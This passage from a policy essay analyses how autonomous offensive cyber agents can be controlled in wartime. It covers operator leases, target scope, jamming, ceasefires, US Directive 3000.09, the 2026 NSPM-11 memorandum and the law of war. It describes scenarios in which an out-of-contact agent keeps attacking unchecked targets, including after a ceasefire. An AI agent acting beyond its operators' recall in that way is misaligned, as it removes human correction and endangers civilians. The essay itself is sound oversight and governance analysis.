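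If there is a link, keeping the model on the operator's own systems is clearly the best of the three options for this job. If there is no link, a fixed tool aimed at the 40 machines is probably safer than an adaptive agent under a lease that nothing enforces. The drawback is that a fixed tool will often fail when the network differs from the plan.

### What war does to the limits

Commanders have reasons to loosen these bounds in wartime. According to a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without publishing it. The new text suggests that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them.

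The doctrine covers targeting in general, not cyber operations specifically. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets on its own. Both accounts can be true, since the official described present practice and the doctrine concerns future operations. But the doctrine does suggest pressure toward less human involvement.

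Jamming adds to that pressure. If the enemy can block the link for 12 hours at a time, a 10-minute lease makes the operation almost impossible, and a commander will ask for a lease of a day. At 5 requests a second, that allows the agent 432,000 requests after the last contact. The commander may also want to replace the list of 40 addresses with "any machine that supports the supply network", because nobody will be able to add to the list later. Each change is reasonable by itself, but together they let the agent act on targets that nobody has checked while it is out of contact.

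Richoux and Corbett describe a "control deficit" for agentic AI in cyberspace, in which conditions reinforce one another and are hard to fix separately. Leases and scope seem to interact in the same way. An agent that contacts its operator less often needs more discretion, and the operator's inability to reach it matters more as that discretion grows.

An agent with no link also cannot be told that a war has ended. If the two sides agree to a ceasefire at hour 20, the agent carries on for the remaining 28 hours, or 504,000 requests at the full rate. An operator who keeps the model at home can stop sending commands at once. Under an enforced 10-minute lease, the operator can decline to renew, and the agent stops within ten minutes.

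The report also warns that several autonomous agents from one side may interfere with each other or with human spies already in the same network. An operator who is in contact can move one of them aside. The most serious risk in the report is an attack that accidentally reaches systems connected to nuclear command, because the two governments might have very little time to explain what had happened.

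Some of these decisions are easier to make before the fighting starts. An operator can require the same signatures for extending a lease or widening the scope as for the original order. Parkinson and colleagues' rule that stronger permissions should lapse sooner would fit well here. An agent that has been out of contact for an hour might still be allowed to read files, but the operator would hold back the tool that damages machines until someone approved its use. Losing contact should never give an agent more freedom. The most dangerous arrangement would have the agent attack when it loses contact, because an ordinary cable fault could then start an attack.

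An agent that stops when it loses contact gives the enemy a reason to jam communications. An operator could remove that reason by letting the agent continue, but that would turn the second design into the third.

### What governments require

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, leaves out cyber operations. The Federation of American Scientists reported in 2012 that the first version, issued that year, listed degraded communications and enemy cyber attacks among the causes of failure in such weapons. Nextgov's *Pentagon exempts cyber weapons from collateral damage directive* (2012) adds that the directive called for rigorous checks that a weapon could end an engagement if it had not finished within a set time. This requirement is close to a lease, but the directive exempted autonomous systems for cyberspace operations.

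The Department of Defense kept the exclusion when it revised the directive in 2023. According to the department's summary, the weapons the directive covers must let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and must have performed well under realistic conditions. The exclusion means that the directive sets no rules for designing or testing a cyber agent, but it doesn't exempt the agent from the law of war.

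A newer version may exist. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days of 5 June 2026, or by 3 September, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also gives early September as the date. In late July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still treated the update as forthcoming. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, so anyone who relies on the 2023 exclusion should check whether it still applies.

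The memorandum covers AI across US defence and intelligence. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. The memorandum still requires systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor what a system does and correct it when necessary. An agent with no link to its operator would struggle to meet that definition once deployed.

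Under the memorandum, agencies must also ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which their missions depend. This removes one outside limit, because a model provider could no longer close a government account as Anthropic closed the espionage group's accounts. The government would need its own way to stop the system. On a hostile network, the two requirements may conflict. If an agent stops when the enemy jams its link, the enemy can disable it by jamming, but if it keeps operating, the operator can't correct it. The drafters may have been thinking more of suppliers and sabotage than of jamming, and a classified annex may deal with such cases.

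Private companies may also take part in these operations. According to an analysis in Just Security, nothing in a 2026 US memo on cyber operations that companies carry out for the government rules out long-running AI agents. The analysis infers that the administration is probably open to them. The lack of a prohibition is weaker than a policy that permits such agents, but it would leave a contractor with few specific rules.

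Britain's National Cyber Force, which conducts the country's offensive cyber operations, said in 2023 that its operations should be accountable, precise and calibrated. An operator who can't observe an agent or call it back would find it hard to show that an operation met any of these principles.

International law also sets some limits. In an armed conflict, an attacker must distinguish military targets from civilian ones and take feasible precautions to protect civilians. The March 2026 report argues that an operation may be inherently indiscriminate if the risk of losing control of the agent is high enough, whatever is on its target list. It also discusses legal review of such agents as new weapons before their use. These rules don't govern intelligence work or covert action in the same way, so for those the report discusses domestic oversight as the source of limits. In the United States,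 covert action typically needs the president's authorisation and is subject to congressional oversight.

The report recommends that high-risk offensive operations with these agents require executive-level authorisation and a documented risk assessment. For the 40 supply machines, the assessment could state which of the three designs the operator will use, what the agent does when contact fails, who can recall it, and the latest time it can still be running. The official who signs can change the order later if the model stays at home, but with no link, signing is the last decision any person makes about the operation, and the official has to approve action on machines and in situations that nobody has seen yet. The report concludes that if a state can't meet the report's proposed standards, the danger of losing control probably makes deployment unjustifiable in high-risk cases.
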